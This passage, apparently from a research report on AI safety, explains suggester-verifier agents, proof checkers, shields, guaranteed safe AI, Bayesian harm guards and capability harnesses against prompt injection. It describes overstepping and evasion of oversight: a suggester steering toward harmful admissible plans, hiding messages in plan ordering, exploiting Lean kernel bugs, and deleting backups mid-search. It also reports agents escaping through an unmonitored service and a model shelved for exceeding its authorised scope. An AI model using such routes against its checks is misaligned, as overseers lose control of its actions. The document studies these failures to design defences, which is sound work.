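The second assumption is that the definition of EU counts everything the designers care about and that its model of the storage system matches the real disks. Kang and Kim stress that a proof establishes neither. If the model leaves out a connection that the real system has, a proof about the model can be valid while the real system does something the model rules out.

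### Three proposals

Suppose the storage firm rebuilds its planner in this way. It defines expected utility (EU) as the expected saving in euros, minus the expected cost of outages, minus €1 million times the probability of permanently losing any file. (Fallenstein and Soares scale utilities from 0 to 1, but euros are easier to read and rank the plans the same way.) The fallback leaves the storage unchanged, which we assume for now is perfectly safe, so its EU is €0. The suggester makes one proposal on each of three occasions.

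The suggester first proposes moving old files to cheaper disks, the plan worth €6,000 in the earlier example. It supplies a valid proof that the plan is worth at least €0, and the agent moves the files.

The second proposal is to keep only one copy of each duplicated file, which is worth €9,000. But the proof assumes that two files are identical whenever short codes calculated from their contents match, which is almost always true but isn't a theorem. The verifier rejects the proof, so the agent does nothing and the firm misses out on the €9,000, even though the plan was good. A stronger suggester might have proved the target theorem by instead calculating how unlikely an accidental match is, and the agent would then have carried out the plan.

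The third proposal moves every file to a free public server. It saves €20,000, causes no outages and loses nothing, so by the firm's definition it is worth €20,000. The suggester proves this, and the agent carries out the plan. But outsiders can now read the files, which costs the firm €500,000.

| Proposal | EU as defined | True expected worth | Valid proof? | Agent's choice | Expected result for the firm |
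|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper disks | €6,000 | €6,000 | Yes | The proposal | €6,000 |
| Removing duplicates | €9,000 | €9,000 | No | The fallback | €0 |
| Public server | €20,000 | −€480,000 | Yes | The proposal | −€480,000 |

In the third case, the error was in the firm's definition. The verifier worked correctly, because the plan does score higher than the fallback under that definition.

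People who use AI to write mathematical proofs have had similar trouble. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes AI agents that helped to formalise a branch of statistics, and calls a valid proof of a wrongly stated goal the project's most dangerous failure. Three faulty statements passed several rounds of the AI's own review before a person caught them by constructing counterexamples. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one group of agents, the checker accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition.

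### Where the pattern comes from

Fallenstein and Soares adopted a division between an untrusted producer and a trusted checker that computer scientists had used for decades to avoid trusting complicated programs.

An early example is the LCF theorem prover, which Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s. In LCF, a theorem is a special type of data that only a few functions can create, one for each basic rule of inference. Users can write search programs as elaborate as they like, but these programs can produce a theorem only by calling those functions one step at a time. A mistake in the search may waste hours, but it can't produce a false theorem. LCF checks only that each step follows from earlier ones, whatever the theorem is about.

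Some critics thought that expanding every proof into basic steps would always be too slow for large problems. They preferred to prove once that a shortcut is valid and then use it without expanding it. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* argues that nobody had adequately shown that this was necessary. This matters for verifier design because every shortcut adds to what people have to trust.

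*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applies the same division to an operating system that has to run somebody else's code in its kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. The kernel publishes a safety policy, which might specify the parts of memory a program may read or change. Whoever writes the program supplies a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once and can then run the program without monitoring it.

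In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula points out that the host can validate the proof without cryptography or an outside authority. It doesn't matter who wrote the program or whether somebody altered it on the way, as long as the proof fits the program that arrives. In *Agora* (2024), which similarly divides the work of checking software security, untrusted parties do the complicated analysis and small trusted validators check the results.

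Unlike the suggester-verifier agent, proof-carrying code guarantees only that a program will never break a safety policy about memory and instructions, which a formal model can describe closely. The program may still be useless. Fallenstein and Soares's target theorem compares a plan with a fallback and covers usefulness as well as harm, but this requires a definition of expected utility that covers the relevant parts of the world, which is far harder to write than a policy about memory.

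Building such an agent is also hard. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe an attempt in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can inspect, build and reprogram one another. They had designed the agent and partly proved it correct, and estimated that finishing would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. Some of the difficulty came from requiring the agent to approve changes to itself. But even in this toy world, each of the suggester's proofs had to include a formal copy of the world and of the utility function.

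### How far to trust the checker

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, follows the same pattern, and a core program called the kernel makes the final check. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that trusting a Lean proof means trusting that the kernel was built correctly. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so one such bug would be enough to get any plan past a verifier based on that kernel.

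Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026. A user found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a second bug, which was more serious because it could also defeat the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs. A separately written checker lacked this bug but had another, and a single proof could exploit both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three more soundness problems that AI-driven attacks on the kernel uncovered.

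These bugs break a stated assumption of the argument for the suggester-verifier agent, so they don't refute the argument. But if that assumption is slightly false, the guarantee no longer holds for every suggester. A strong suggester might find a bug that a weak one would almost never hit on by accident, so the agent's safety would again depend on the suggester being weak.

The fix is to make the checker small and prove it correct. *Verified proof checking for higher-order logic* (Abrahamsson, 2020) presents a checker with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. People still have to trust the hardware and the tool that checked that proof.

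A sound kernel also needs strict settings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions an audit that rejected 19 of 44 Lean-compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result without proving it. As *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) explains, a successful check establishes a statement only relative to the definitions, imported results and axioms behind it. The storage firm's verifier should therefore reject any proof that uses an axiom outside a fixed list.

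### Better on average can still be harmful

An action that does at least as well as the fallback in expectation may still cause a disaster. Suppose the suggester finds a plan that saves €30,000 but has a 2% chance of destroying the firm's files. Its expected utility is

$$30{,}000 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

The plan beats the fallback, so the verifier accepts it. If the agent carries out a plan like this every month, the firm has a 22% chance of losing its files within a year. That may be a sensible gamble if the files are really worth €1 million, but not if losing them would bankrupt the firm.

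The firm could also require a proof that the plan is no more likely than the fallback to lose a file. The 2% plan would fail this test. A stricter rule, that the plan must have no chance of losing a file, would probably reject every plan, because any disk can break.

Both rules still compare the plan with the fallback, so they guarantee little if the fallback is poor. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. But suppose the firm has no other copies of its files, and its old disks have a 5% chance of failing this month. The expected utility of doing nothing is then −€50,000. A plan that saves nothing and has a 4% chance of losing the files has an expected utility of −€40,000, so it passes both the original test and the stricter one.

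Doing nothing can also become dangerous partway through a task. An agent that has moved half of a database shouldn't stop there, and an agent driving a car on a motorway shouldn't stop steering. The designers need a fallback that is acceptable in every situation the agent can get into, including those created by plans it has accepted. They also have to write the fallback without the suggester's help, since nobody checks it against anything else.

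### What a strong suggester can still choose

The verifier only accepts or rejects plans, so the suggester determines which admissible plan the agent carries out. Suppose training has given the suggester a preference for one supplier's disks. It could always propose a plan that buys those disks and saves €1, even when it has found others that save €6,000. The proof would still be valid, because the guarantee only requires a plan to save more than €0.

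Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this freedom in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*. In their main test, a system schedules a household battery for a day. An untrusted program proposes the next four hours of charging. A trusted verifier simulates the plan and cuts it off before the first step that would break a physical limit. A second check uses an estimate of future costs to cut off steps that look too expensive. If no steps remain, a slow but trusted optimiser picks the next one.

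Six language models each served as the proposer. Two of them broke the limits in at least 98% of runs when the system carried out their proposals unchecked. With the verifier, none of the six broke a limit. An attacker that knew exactly how the verifier worked also broke no limits, although it broke them in every run when the verifier was absent. The most it could do was get its plans rejected, which left the optimiser to do all the work. When Zhou and colleagues gradually improved a proposer from random to nearly perfect, the share of the optimiser's work that the system avoided rose from 24% to 90%, and the system still broke no limits.

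A battery has few rules and the verifier can simulate them exactly, so the design nearly guarantees that there are no violations. The costs are more informative than the absence of violations. Without the second check, a simple forecasting program produced plans that broke no limits but cost 44.5% more than the optimiser's. A network trained to find expensive plans within the limits raised the extra cost to 57%. With the second check, the extra cost fell to 0.6% for the forecasting program and 1.4% for the network.

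That check is less reliable than the verifier's because it depends on a learned estimate. In another test, on scheduling power stations, an attacker with no limit on its costs got plans accepted that exceeded the intended cost allowance, but it still broke no physical limit.

If the definition of EU is correct, selection can only reduce the firm's gains. Selection becomes dangerous when the definition has a gap. A suggester that ranks plans by the firm's definition will put the public server, at €20,000, above the cheaper disks, at €6,000, without intending harm. As with the original planner, a longer search is more likely to find such a plan.

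The firm could reduce this freedom by separating the choice of plan from the proof. It would draw one plan at random from those its staff might write, and the suggester would only try to prove the target theorem for that plan. The suggester couldn't make any plan more likely than it was in the draw, because it could only withhold a proof. If the attempt failed, the firm would have to use the fallback instead of drawing again. Otherwise, the suggester could withhold proofs until a particular plan came up. This method excludes any plan the staff wouldn't have thought of.

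The choice of plan can carry a message too. Suppose a plan moves 20 files and the order doesn't affect its expected utility (EU). All of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders can then pass, so by choosing one, the suggester can send 61 bits to anyone who reads the log. If EU covered the effects of such messages, a harmful one would lower the score and the proof would fail, but a realistic definition of EU is unlikely to cover those effects. The verifier can close this particular channel by accepting only alphabetical order.

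### Why the suggester needs containment

The guarantee compares two actions the agent could take after the suggester has finished. It doesn't cover what the suggester does while it is running. Suppose the suggester has access to the company network and deletes the backups while looking for a plan. It then returns an error, so the agent follows its fallback and does nothing. The target theorem still holds, because the backups were gone before the agent chose, and from that point the agent did exactly as well as the fallback would have.

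A search is especially likely to have side effects when it tests candidates on real systems. Kang and Kim describe the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 as proposing programs, running them against a target and keeping those that worked, so each test was itself an action. A proof search doesn't need to test anything on a real system, so the storage suggester can work entirely from a list of files and a formal model of the disks.

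The designers should therefore run the suggester inside a barrier whose only exit is the verifier. Kang and Kim note that a monitor contains a program only if every path out passes through the monitor, and that in July the agents got out through an unmonitored service for downloading software. At the storage firm, the suggester would have no network connection and no access to the disks, and its output would go only to the verifier. If the proof passes, the agent receives the plan. As with the boxed oracles, nobody reads the proof, and the agent acts at a fixed time.

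The verifier should also run separately from the suggester. Kumar and Fallenstein's prototype put the suggester's code in the same program as the verifier, which made the program easier to reason about formally. On a real computer, an untrusted suggester in the same process might alter the verifier's memory, and the first of the Lean bugs required this kind of shared process.

This barrier should be easier to build than one around an ordinary agent, which needs files, tools and often the Internet. The suggester needs only a processor, some memory and a way to pass text to the verifier. But a suggester with more computing power can still look for flaws in the barrier, including mistakes in how the verifier reads the text.

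## Specifying what the verifier checks

Once the verifier is the suggester's only way out, the agent is only as safe as the property the verifier checks. The plan to put every file on a public server passed because the firm's definition of expected utility had a gap. Such gaps are easiest to avoid in a small system, where designers can list every state and everything that could happen next.

### A shield for a small system

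In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a verifier for systems of this kind, which they call a shield. They compute it before the agent starts, using a safety specification, which states what must never happen, and an abstraction, which is a simplified world model. The abstraction lists every way the environment might respond to each action, but not how likely each response is.

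Suppose the storage firm keeps up to five copies of its archive. Each week the agent may delete a copy, add one or do nothing, and then at most one copy fails. The copying software compares three existing copies before it writes a new one, so it can't run with fewer than three. The specification is that the firm must always have at least one copy.

A verifier that checked only the coming week would let the agent go down to two copies. Nobody could then add another, and two failures would destroy the archive. The shield's designers avoid this by working backwards:

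1. List every state that meets the specification, which here means one to five copies.
2. Strike out any state where every available action might lead off the list.
3. Repeat until a pass strikes nothing out.

The first pass strikes out one copy, because that copy may fail whatever the agent does. The second strikes out two copies, because a failure would leave one. The third pass changes nothing. With three copies the agent can add a fourth, and a failure then only brings it back to three. If Next(s, a) is the set of states that might follow action a in state s, each pass computes

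$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Next}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game against the environment and call the surviving states the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every state that might follow is in that region.

| Copies now | Delete one | Leave alone | Add one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | No room |
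| 4 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The designers can put the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of allowed actions, or after it, where it replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, with either version, the agent never violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking it could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield is therefore a sound and complete verifier relative to the abstraction.

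Neither proof depends on how the agent chooses, so an agent that knew everything about the disks would get the same list of allowed actions as one that chose at random.

The experiments were all simulations. In one, an agent learning to drive a car around a block never crashed and learned faster with a shield, while without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, a shield ensured that a submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's scores were about the same as without it. A shield for a 100-litre water tank had to intervene further in advance, because the tank's valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres flow in per second, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Computing this shield meant solving a game with 602 states, which took less than a second.

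The number of states grows quickly with the number of archives. One archive has six possible states, from zero to five copies, but 20 archives have 6^20 combinations, or about 3.7 quadrillion. If the archives don't affect one another, the firm can build a small shield for each one instead of a single shield for all 20. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that shields and similar methods must each give up generality, speed or exactness.

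The abstraction can also be wrong. If two disks share a power supply, both copies on them might fail in the same week, leaving a firm that had three copies and just added a fourth with only two. The guarantee doesn't cover that week. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but consider it unavoidable because which actions are safe depends on the state of the environment.

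### From a list of states to a model of the world

Nobody can list every possible state of a hospital or an economy. For such open environments, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with the same parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, which can be either a proof that the system never violates the specification in the world model or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

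They compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They argue that testing alone can't give the same confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a failure and the world may change after the test.

The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

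| Part | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-generated causal models, tested against human ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proven to be sound simplifications of physics; 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with neural networks standing for human concepts; 5: parts written by AI and audited by people | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want in every context |
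| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1–2: tests, improvised or standard; 3–5: tests that a program varies automatically | 6–7: searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | 8: a known limit on what a finite search has missed; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof that people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at grade 8 or above for a strong guarantee. The archive shield has a verifier at grade 9, but its specification is only at grade 3, and its world model is probably at grade 3 too. A single system can also mix grades. For example, a car's designers might model its sensors very rigorously and the pedestrians around it much more loosely.

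People are too complicated to predict exactly, but the archive example suggests a way to model them. Its abstraction allows for a disk failure every week instead of predicting which weeks a disk will fail, and the shield has to handle that. A model of pedestrians can likewise include a range of things each one might do, and the verifier has to check all of them. A wider range makes the guarantee safer, but fewer plans will pass.

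Some safety requirements are hard to specify formally. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so a formal rule would need a very detailed world model. The designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A proxy that is easier to measure may stop tracking harm once the system optimises against it.

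Some requirements are easier to specify for a whole system than for one of its parts. Engineers can't formally define what it means for a camera image to show a pedestrian, but they can define what it means for the car to hit one. AI can also help by finding plans that meet one candidate specification but not another. If the storage firm had compared "every file is recoverable" with "every file is recoverable and only staff can read it", the AI could have found the public-server plan, which meets only the first, and a person reviewing it would have seen that the firm needed the second.

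Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. A rule such as "at least one copy survives" allows this, because an agent gains nothing more from the rule once its plan meets it. An agent that maximises savings, by contrast, can always look for another euro to save.

The examples apply the same three headings to problems of very different difficulty, from translating programs between programming languages to stabilising the climate. For program translation, the specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain security flaws, and the world model covers the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. For the climate, the world model has to cover the response to interventions nobody has tried, and the specification has to define a healthy ecosystem.

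After deployment, the designers should keep checking whether the world behaves as the model allows. If it doesn't, a trusted backup system takes over and brings things to a safe state. They can also limit how long each guarantee has to last. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a plan that is proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

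Suppose the archive's model is wrong in at most one week in 1,000. The guarantee then has at least a 95% chance of holding over one year but only 59% over ten, so it makes sense for the firm to check its disks and renew the guarantee every year.

### Can anyone build the world model?

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, write a verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still behave badly if φ is false, for example if the proof assumes that two disks won't fail together and they do. It can also behave badly if ψ is the wrong requirement. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to collect as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and collects the same dirt again. Nobody can prove that ψ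 is the right requirement, because that would take a separate formal definition of what people want.

Andrew Dickson concentrates on φ in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols in a model, and that people can get strong guarantees only about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. The threats that worry people most involve biology and human behaviour, which are too complex to model well, and nobody can measure their starting conditions completely.

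Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this objection. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, since toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. But they had already answered the general objection in three ways.

First, the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that an uncertain model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This only works for doubts the modellers know how to express, so it doesn't help with a danger they never thought of.

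They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must have an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an agent only has to predict how its own plan will go, and it can correct course along the way. The verifier's model has to include every way a permitted plan could do harm, and people have to be able to trust it.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. That is true, but how much a proof adds depends on how likely the model is to omit the real danger, which varies by domain. Suppose testing has reduced a system's failures within the model to 1%, and a proof removes the rest. If the chance of such an omission is 0.1%, the proof cuts the total risk from about 1.1%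 to 0.1%. If the chance is 5%, the proof cuts the risk only from about 6% to 5%.

Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for agents that deal with people and living things, and weakest for software and locks. Russell and colleagues point out that the correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a machine that its designers know. Dalrymple and colleagues list several projects that are closer to software and locks, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. The model can leave something out even for systems like these, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

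### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple led the programme at first, and its original plan was to develop tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and to fund a dedicated team to train AI to use them.

ARIA dropped the plan for a training team in 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explains that the programme would more likely than not have selected nobody. After watching the last four or five frontier models, its leaders expected many of the abilities they needed to emerge soon without their help. The programme instead put its effort into a more ambitious set of tools.

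Nora Ammann has since become director of the programme and written a second version of its thesis. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is now moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware that people already use. Their targets include the containment of AI agents and the code on millions of Android phones. ARIA has a further call for proposals open and expects to fund a few projects through it.

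A world model of software or a chip can closely match the real system, so these projects are a good test of the proof tools. They are a much weaker test of whether anyone can model a hospital.

### A guard that estimates the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed a guard that uses many hypotheses about how the world works instead of a single world model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe the mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The guard gives each hypothesis a weight and updates the weights as data come in. It calculates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm under each hypothesis, combines these probabilities, and blocks the action if the result is too high.

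The simplest way to combine them is to take a weighted average. If w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h and p(h) the probability of harm that it predicts, the average is

$$H = \sum_h w(h)\,p(h)$$

One term in this sum belongs to the true hypothesis, h*. The other terms can't be negative, so H is at least w(h*)p(h*), and therefore

$$p(h^*) \le \frac{H}{w(h^*)}$$

If the guard's average is 0.2% and the true hypothesis has a weight of 10%, the real probability of harm is at most 2%.

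Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so nobody can look up its weight. But its weight seldom falls far below where it started. A false hypothesis gains on the true one only by predicting the data better, and data that the true hypothesis generates rarely allow that for long. The chance that the true hypothesis ever drops below δ times its initial weight w₀ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

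$$p(h^*) \le \frac{H}{\delta\, w_0(h^*)}$$

This bound can be very strict. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1% and the storage firm sets δ to 1%. To guarantee that an action has less than a 1% chance of destroying the archive, the guard must block every action with an average above one in a million. Such a guard would reject most useful plans. The threshold can be looser if the data have already raised the true hypothesis's weight, or if the firm accepts a less certain guarantee.

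The bound also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list from the start. If its initial weight is zero, data can never raise it and the bound is meaningless. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agents depend on the same assumption. Each hypothesis also has to assign a probability to "harm", so somebody has to specify what "harm" means.

In exchange, the guard might improve as computing power grows. Exact weights are usually impossible to compute, so Bengio's approach trains a neural network to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a larger network or longer training to make the approximation more accurate, and the training can continue while the system is in use. A firm that bought faster computers for its suggester could then use some of that power for the guard. A shield can't improve this way, because more computing power doesn't make its abstraction more accurate.

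This claim needs two qualifications. First, an approximation that becomes exact only in the limit may be badly wrong today. Methods that guarantee accuracy only in the limit are at grade 6 on Dalrymple and colleagues' own scale for verifiers, two grades below a strong guarantee, although designers can estimate the remaining error by sampling. Second, more training on a fixed list of hypotheses will not add a hypothesis that is missing from the list.

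Bengio and colleagues develop the idea into a full system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with suitable uncertainty, but it would have no goals of its own. One use would be to guard an agent by estimating whether each proposed action would cause harm. The Scientist AI would have no stake in whether the agent succeeds, whereas a second agent used as the guard might. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue this approach.

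### Language-model agents and ordinary code

A firm that uses a language-model agent today can't wait for a model of the world, but it can write down which tools the agent may use and on which data. Ordinary code can check exactly whether the agent follows these rules. Firms usually do this to guard against prompt injection, in which a model carries out instructions contained in an email or web page it reads.

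*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that divides an agent's work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an address, but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. The policy might allow the program to send a document only to people who can already read it.

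Text in an email can therefore supply a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that may face such attacks, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% solved by a system with no defence.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to everything an agent does. L3M is a harness, the software that turns a model's requests into effects on files, networks and other programs. A person writes a grant that lists what the agent may do. For each permission in the grant, L3M creates a token, an unforgeable value that sets the permission's limits. A network token, for example, lists the sites the agent may contact. Every tool that affects the outside world needs the right token, and the harness doesn't offer the model a tool whose token is missing.

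Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker has already taken control of the model through text it read. That text can change the model's requests but not what the harness allows. The agent can write new tools for itself, but the harness accepts only tools that need no permission the agent lacks. If the agent starts other agents, their grants can't exceed its own.

Suppose the storage planner's grant covers the folder of old files and lists no outside sites. The planner then can't delete the backups or move anything to a public server, however high those plans score. But the grant is the specification, and the harness doesn't check whether the grant itself is wise. If an administrator adds the public server to the list of permitted sites, L3M will allow the planner to move the files there.

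L3M is written in Lean, and Lean proofs cover many of its individual checks. One theorem shows that when a parent agent creates a child, the child's grant does not exceed the parent's. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the checks together make the system safe. People also have to trust the operating system and Lean itself. The version of L3M that Eisenach and colleagues describe uses Lean 4.32.0, which is older than the releases that fixed Lean's soundness bugs in the summer of 2026, so it would be sensible to recheck the proofs with a newer release.

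The design can also limit how far untrusted text influences an agent. For example, an agent sorting bug reports can give each report to a second, temporary agent that has no access to the first agent's files or the network. The second agent reads the report and answers a fixed question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". As with the boxed oracle, the output channel is narrow, so a malicious report might still cause a wrong answer, but it can pass only one of three words, or about 1.6 bits, to the first agent.

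Eisenach and colleagues take the theorems as the evidence for safety, so they did not measure it. They measured how much the limits reduced the agent's performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent a job to do on a computer and tests the result. Every setup used the same model, Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task. L3M calls a tool "tame" if the harness can undo its effects or a token limits its reach in advance.

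| Setup | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell for running commands, unreviewed | 41.7% |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% |
| L3M with tame tools only, and none written by the agent | 24.3% |

L3M solved about a third fewer tasks with tame tools than with a shell. The last two rows differ by a single task, so the test hardly shows whether self-written tools help. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to their harness, which they had not yet tuned. The limits may also explain some of the gap, because Claude Code's shell could reach the Internet and L3M's sandboxed shell could not.

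Eisenach and colleagues also let the agent use the shell under review. A second model judged each command, and the agent could defend its choice. Reviewers eventually accepted around 90% of the commands, and only 2.4% led to a disagreement that would have gone to a person. Success rates barely changed, but the system made about 85% more calls to the models. Because a reviewer can be wrong, they treat this review as an extra defence and rely on the tokens as the actual boundary.

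### Limits that exist only in training

Developers also train models to stay within the scope of their task. In that case no separate program checks each action, so the limit depends on how reliably the model follows it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

In L3M, a model that tries to exceed its grant has no tool for doing so. With a trained limit, the attempt itself is a breach, so a model that oversteps in one task out of 1,000 will commit about ten breaches a day if customers give it 10,000 tasks a day.

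Tests can estimate such a rate, but only for the kinds of task the testers try. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, and users found ways past its precautions within a day. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that testing can catch a problem before release, but a model that passed the same tests might still overstep in situations the tests didn't cover.

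Training can still cover cases that no grant mentions. Suppose the storage planner may edit the firm's price list, and it enters a price wrong by a factor of ten. L3M would allow the edit because the file is within the grant, and could later undo it because the harness keeps the old version. Only a model that has learned what the price list is for would avoid the mistake.

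## Letting the agent rewrite itself

L3M lets an agent write new tools, but the agent can't change the harness that limits them. An agent that could also rewrite its planner, its verifier or its goals would have more room to improve but also more ways to lose the safeguards its designers gave it.

More computing power makes such rewrites harder to supervise, because a stronger agent can design new versions of itself faster than people can review them. At some point the agent has to decide for itself which versions are safe.

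### Approving a successor without predicting it

Suppose the storage planner has designed a successor that searches a thousand times as many plans. The planner can't check the successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because a planner that could do this could already find the same plans, and the successor would be no improvement. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's moves either, but can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

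The planner therefore has to reason from general properties of its successor, such as that it will act only on plans with valid proofs. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with the principle that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose choices the agent can't predict. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The same mathematics could apply to people deciding whether to trust an AI.

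### The argument for a successor of the same kind

Fallenstein and Soares treat a rewrite as an ordinary action, so their suggester-verifier agent needs a proof that the rewrite has at least the expected utility of the fallback. Suppose action a replaces the agent's policy with a new one, π′. The expected utility of the rewrite is then

$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o', \pi'(o'))$$

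Here P′(o′) is the probability that the successor's first observation is o′, and EU′ is the expected utility of its response. The term with the asterisk covers the chance that the successor never gets to act as designed, for example because somebody tampers with the machine.

Suppose the successor is also a suggester-verifier agent, with its own fallback and a formal theory T′ for its proofs. The old agent, which uses theory T, can then try to prove that the rewrite is acceptable:

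1. If the successor always took its own fallback action, the rewrite would be at least as good as the old agent's fallback.
2. The successor's code shows that it departs from its fallback only when it has a proof in T′ that the new action is at least as good.
3. Whatever T′ proves is true.
4. So the successor always does at least as well as its own fallback, and the rewrite is at least as good as the old agent's fallback.

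Step 1 is an assumption about the world and the new fallback. Suppose the storage planner's old fallback, doing nothing, has an expected worth of −€500 next month because a disk might fail. The successor's fallback is to copy files off any disk that reports errors. There is a 90% chance that it sees no errors and spends nothing, a 9% chance that it sees errors and spends €1,000, and a 1% chance that its computer breaks down and costs the firm €5,000. The expected worth of the rewrite with the new fallback is

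$$0.9 \times 0 - 0.09 \times 1{,}000 - 0.01 \times 5{,}000 = -140$$

This beats −€500, so step 1 holds. The successor may do much better than −€140, and the old planner doesn't need to know how.

The trouble comes from step 3. If □ with the subscript T′ means "T′ proves", the old agent's theory T has to prove, for every property φ that the argument uses,

$$\forall n:\; \Box_{T'}\,\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n)$$

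The designers made the same assumption when they trusted the original agent, but they could rely on their own confidence in T, whereas the agent has to prove that assumption.

### The Löbian obstacle

The simplest choice would be for both agents to use the same theory, so that T′ = T. Now let φ be the statement "0 = 1". Step 3 becomes "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

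$$T \vdash \mathrm{Con}(T) \;\Longrightarrow\; T \text{ is inconsistent}$$

The theorem applies to any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. ZFC is one.

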